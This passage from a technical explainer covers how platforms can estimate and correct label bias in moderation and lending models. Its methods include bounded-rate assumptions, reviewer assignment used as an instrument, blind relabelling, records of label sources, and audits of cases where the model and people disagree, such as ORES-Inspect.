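Narrower limits require an assumption about similar items. Valdrighi and colleagues assume a maximum rate at which the chance of a positive label can change as an item's features change. Suppose the maximum is 0.1 per unit of distance, and 30% of reviewed posts of a certain kind are violations. An unreviewed post two units away then has a 10% to 50% chance of being a violation. In the lending simulation, this assumption narrowed the limits to an average width of 0.08.

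The maximum rate cannot be learned from accepted cases alone, because very different patterns beyond the threshold would fit the same accepted data. The researchers suggest asking experts or accepting some applicants at random. In their simulation, where the true rate was 0.15, 200 random acceptances gave an average estimate of 0.46, and 10,000 gave 0.21. The method is designed to overestimate the rate so that the limits are more likely to be valid.

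The assumption suits credit scores better than language. Adding "not" to a sentence can turn a threat into a reassurance, and one new code word can turn a harmless post into an insult. A maximum rate of change large enough to allow for these cases could push the limits back towards 0 and 1.

### Using differences between reviewers

Another method uses differences in which cases people choose to examine. Chen and colleagues treat the assignment of a case to a decision-maker as an *instrument*, meaning something that affects whether the case gets a label but is otherwise unrelated to the case's true status.

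Suppose a platform randomly assigns user reports to two screeners, who decide which ones to send to specialists. Only the specialists' verdicts become labels.

| | Screener A | Screener B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reports sent to specialists | 60% | 30% |
| Reports that specialists confirm as violations | 24% | 15% |
| Reports with no label | 40% | 70% |
| Possible share of violations | 24–64% | 15–85% |

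Both percentages of reports in the first two rows are shares of all the reports the screener received. Reports were assigned at random, so both screeners received the same mix, apart from chance differences. The true share of violations must therefore lie in both ranges, which puts it between 24% and 64%. B's labels don't narrow A's range here, but they would have if B had sent specialists enough reports of the kinds A ignored.

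An exact answer requires a stronger assumption. Screener A sent 30 percentage points more reports than screener B, and specialists confirmed nine percentage points more violations. The exact method divides nine by 30 and takes the result, 30%, as the share of violations among all reports. This is wrong if both screeners send the most obvious violations first. The reports that neither sends might then contain only 5% violations, and the true share would be 26%.

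Even the range depends on several conditions:

- The platform assigns cases at random, at least among cases with the same recorded features.
- Screeners differ in which cases they send on.
- The screener affects whether a case gets a label, but not what the label is.
- Every kind of case has some chance of getting a label.

Ordinary moderation often fails the third condition because the person who opens a post also records the verdict. If a lenient reviewer records fewer violations, the difference may come from how that reviewer reads the rule. Separate specialists avoid this problem only if they don't know who sent the case.

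Chen and colleagues tested their approach on 10,459 loan applications with known repayment outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers, assigned applications to them at random and hid the outcomes of rejected applications. The officers' decisions depended partly on information the model couldn't see. Inverse-probability weighting based on the recorded features gave about the same accuracy as no correction. Training against the range of possible labels worked better, and its advantage grew as the unseen information became more important. It even beat the exact method when that method's assumption held, perhaps because the ratio is hard to estimate.

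Neither an instrument nor weighting will help with a kind of case that nobody ever labels. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, build on the idea, described earlier, of trusting experts who consistently agree. Their method trains a model to predict the experts' decisions, then checks whether a confident prediction depends on many experts or only a few, so it can estimate agreement even when each case had one expert. But agreement can come from a shared prejudice, and the researchers acknowledge that the data alone can't rule this out. On a platform, reviewers may also agree because they all saw the same model's score.

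### Blind relabelling and records of source

Better sampling doesn't correct wrong verdicts. A platform can measure how often its stored verdicts are wrong by having experienced reviewers judge a random sample again without seeing the original verdict, the score or the author. ORES similarly hid editors' names from volunteers. If reviewers relabel 400 verdicts and find 10% wrong, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. The platform should sample each language and each source of labels separately, because an average can hide a very unreliable group. Some posts need their context restored before a second reviewer can judge them fairly.

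For this to work, the platform has to know where each label came from. A useful record includes:

- how the item reached review, such as a user report, a score or a random draw;
- its chance of selection, if the draw was random;
- who or what gave the verdict, and whether they saw a model's score;
- the versions of the model and policy in use;
- any later appeal or correction.

Microsoft's *Feedback loop for spam prevention*, a patent for a system like Hotmail's, describes a database that stores the result of each vote along with information about the user and the message. If a language model turns out to have mislabelled comments containing "you", engineers can use such a record to find its labels and send them for review. Otherwise, they might have to discard every label from that period. Because the record contains personal information about users and reviewers, the platform has to restrict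 access to it and delete what it no longer needs.

### Keeping audit labels out of training

Labels from a random audit can be used to train a model or to test it, but using the same label for both doesn't work well. The model may memorize its training examples, so its results on them will look too good. One solution is to use each month's audit only for testing, then move it into the training set once a newer audit has replaced it. Copies of the same image need to be kept together in either the training set or the test set.

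Yih and colleagues trained filters on 765,000 Hotmail messages from July to November 2005 and tested them on 150,000 from the first half of December. As in real use, the filters had to classify mail sent after their training data. But users supplied both sets of labels, so a filter could score better by copying users' mistakes. If 3% of the test labels were wrong, a perfect filter would appear to misclassify 3% of the messages. Measuring a smaller error rate would require cleaner test labels, even if the training labels stayed the same.

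### Looking where the model and people disagree

Random audits find few errors in an accurate model. *ORES-Inspect* looks for errors where they are more common. Levonian, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *ORES-Inspect*, describe a tool for editors who want to audit the model that scores Wikipedia edits. It uses 35.6 million edits from 2019 and offers two kinds of disagreement:

- An "unexpected revert" is an edit that ORES considered harmless but someone reverted.
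- An "unexpected consensus" is an edit that ORES considered damaging but nobody reverted within a year.

For instance, an editor can choose edits by newcomers or edits to pages about LGBT history, and then judge whether each one was damaging. This gives the model's developers a count of bad predictions that they can check, rather than a complaint about one.

Checking only disagreements can greatly reduce the number of edits an auditor has to review. Suppose ORES and the community disagree about 1% of edits, and ORES is wrong in half of those cases. An auditor would find 100 errors by checking about 200 disagreements. If ORES made no errors on the edits where it agreed with the community, finding 100 errors by random sampling would require checking about 20,000 edits.

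The tool can't find errors that ORES shares with the community. If patrollers revert a newcomer's good edit and ORES also scored it as damaging, the edit appears in neither list. The share of errors among disagreements is also a poor estimate of the model's overall error rate, so a platform that uses disagreements to find and fix particular problems still needs a random sample to measure how common errors are.

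### Matching the method to the fault

| Fault | Method | Main cost | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody flags some violations | Random audit sample | Many reviews of harmless items | Mistakes by the audit's reviewers |
| Some items are more likely to get a label | Inverse-probability weights | Less stable estimates | Kinds of item with no chance of a label |
| Reviewers never see an uncertain kind of post | Label-driven queue | Delays to other reviews | New violations of a kind that seems settled |
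| Blocking prevents the outcome | Random release | Harm from released violations | Categories too dangerous to release |
| No labels exist below a threshold | Worst-case training | Less decisive scores | Not knowing which items are violations |
| Screeners examine different cases | Assignment as an instrument | Random assignment and separate specialists | Cases that no screener sees |
| Scores or identities influence verdicts | Blind relabelling | A second review, sometimes with context restored | Misreadings that both reviewers share |
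| One source produces bad labels | Records of each label's source | Storage and privacy protection | Errors that nobody has noticed |
| The test repeats the training data's errors | Separate audit labels from independent reviewers | Labels unavailable for training while in use | Mistakes in the audit labels |
| A model's errors are hard to find | Audits of disagreements | Expert time | Errors that the model and people share |
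| Reviewers' standards change | Fixed reference set | Repeated reviews of the same items | New wording and new kinds of violation |
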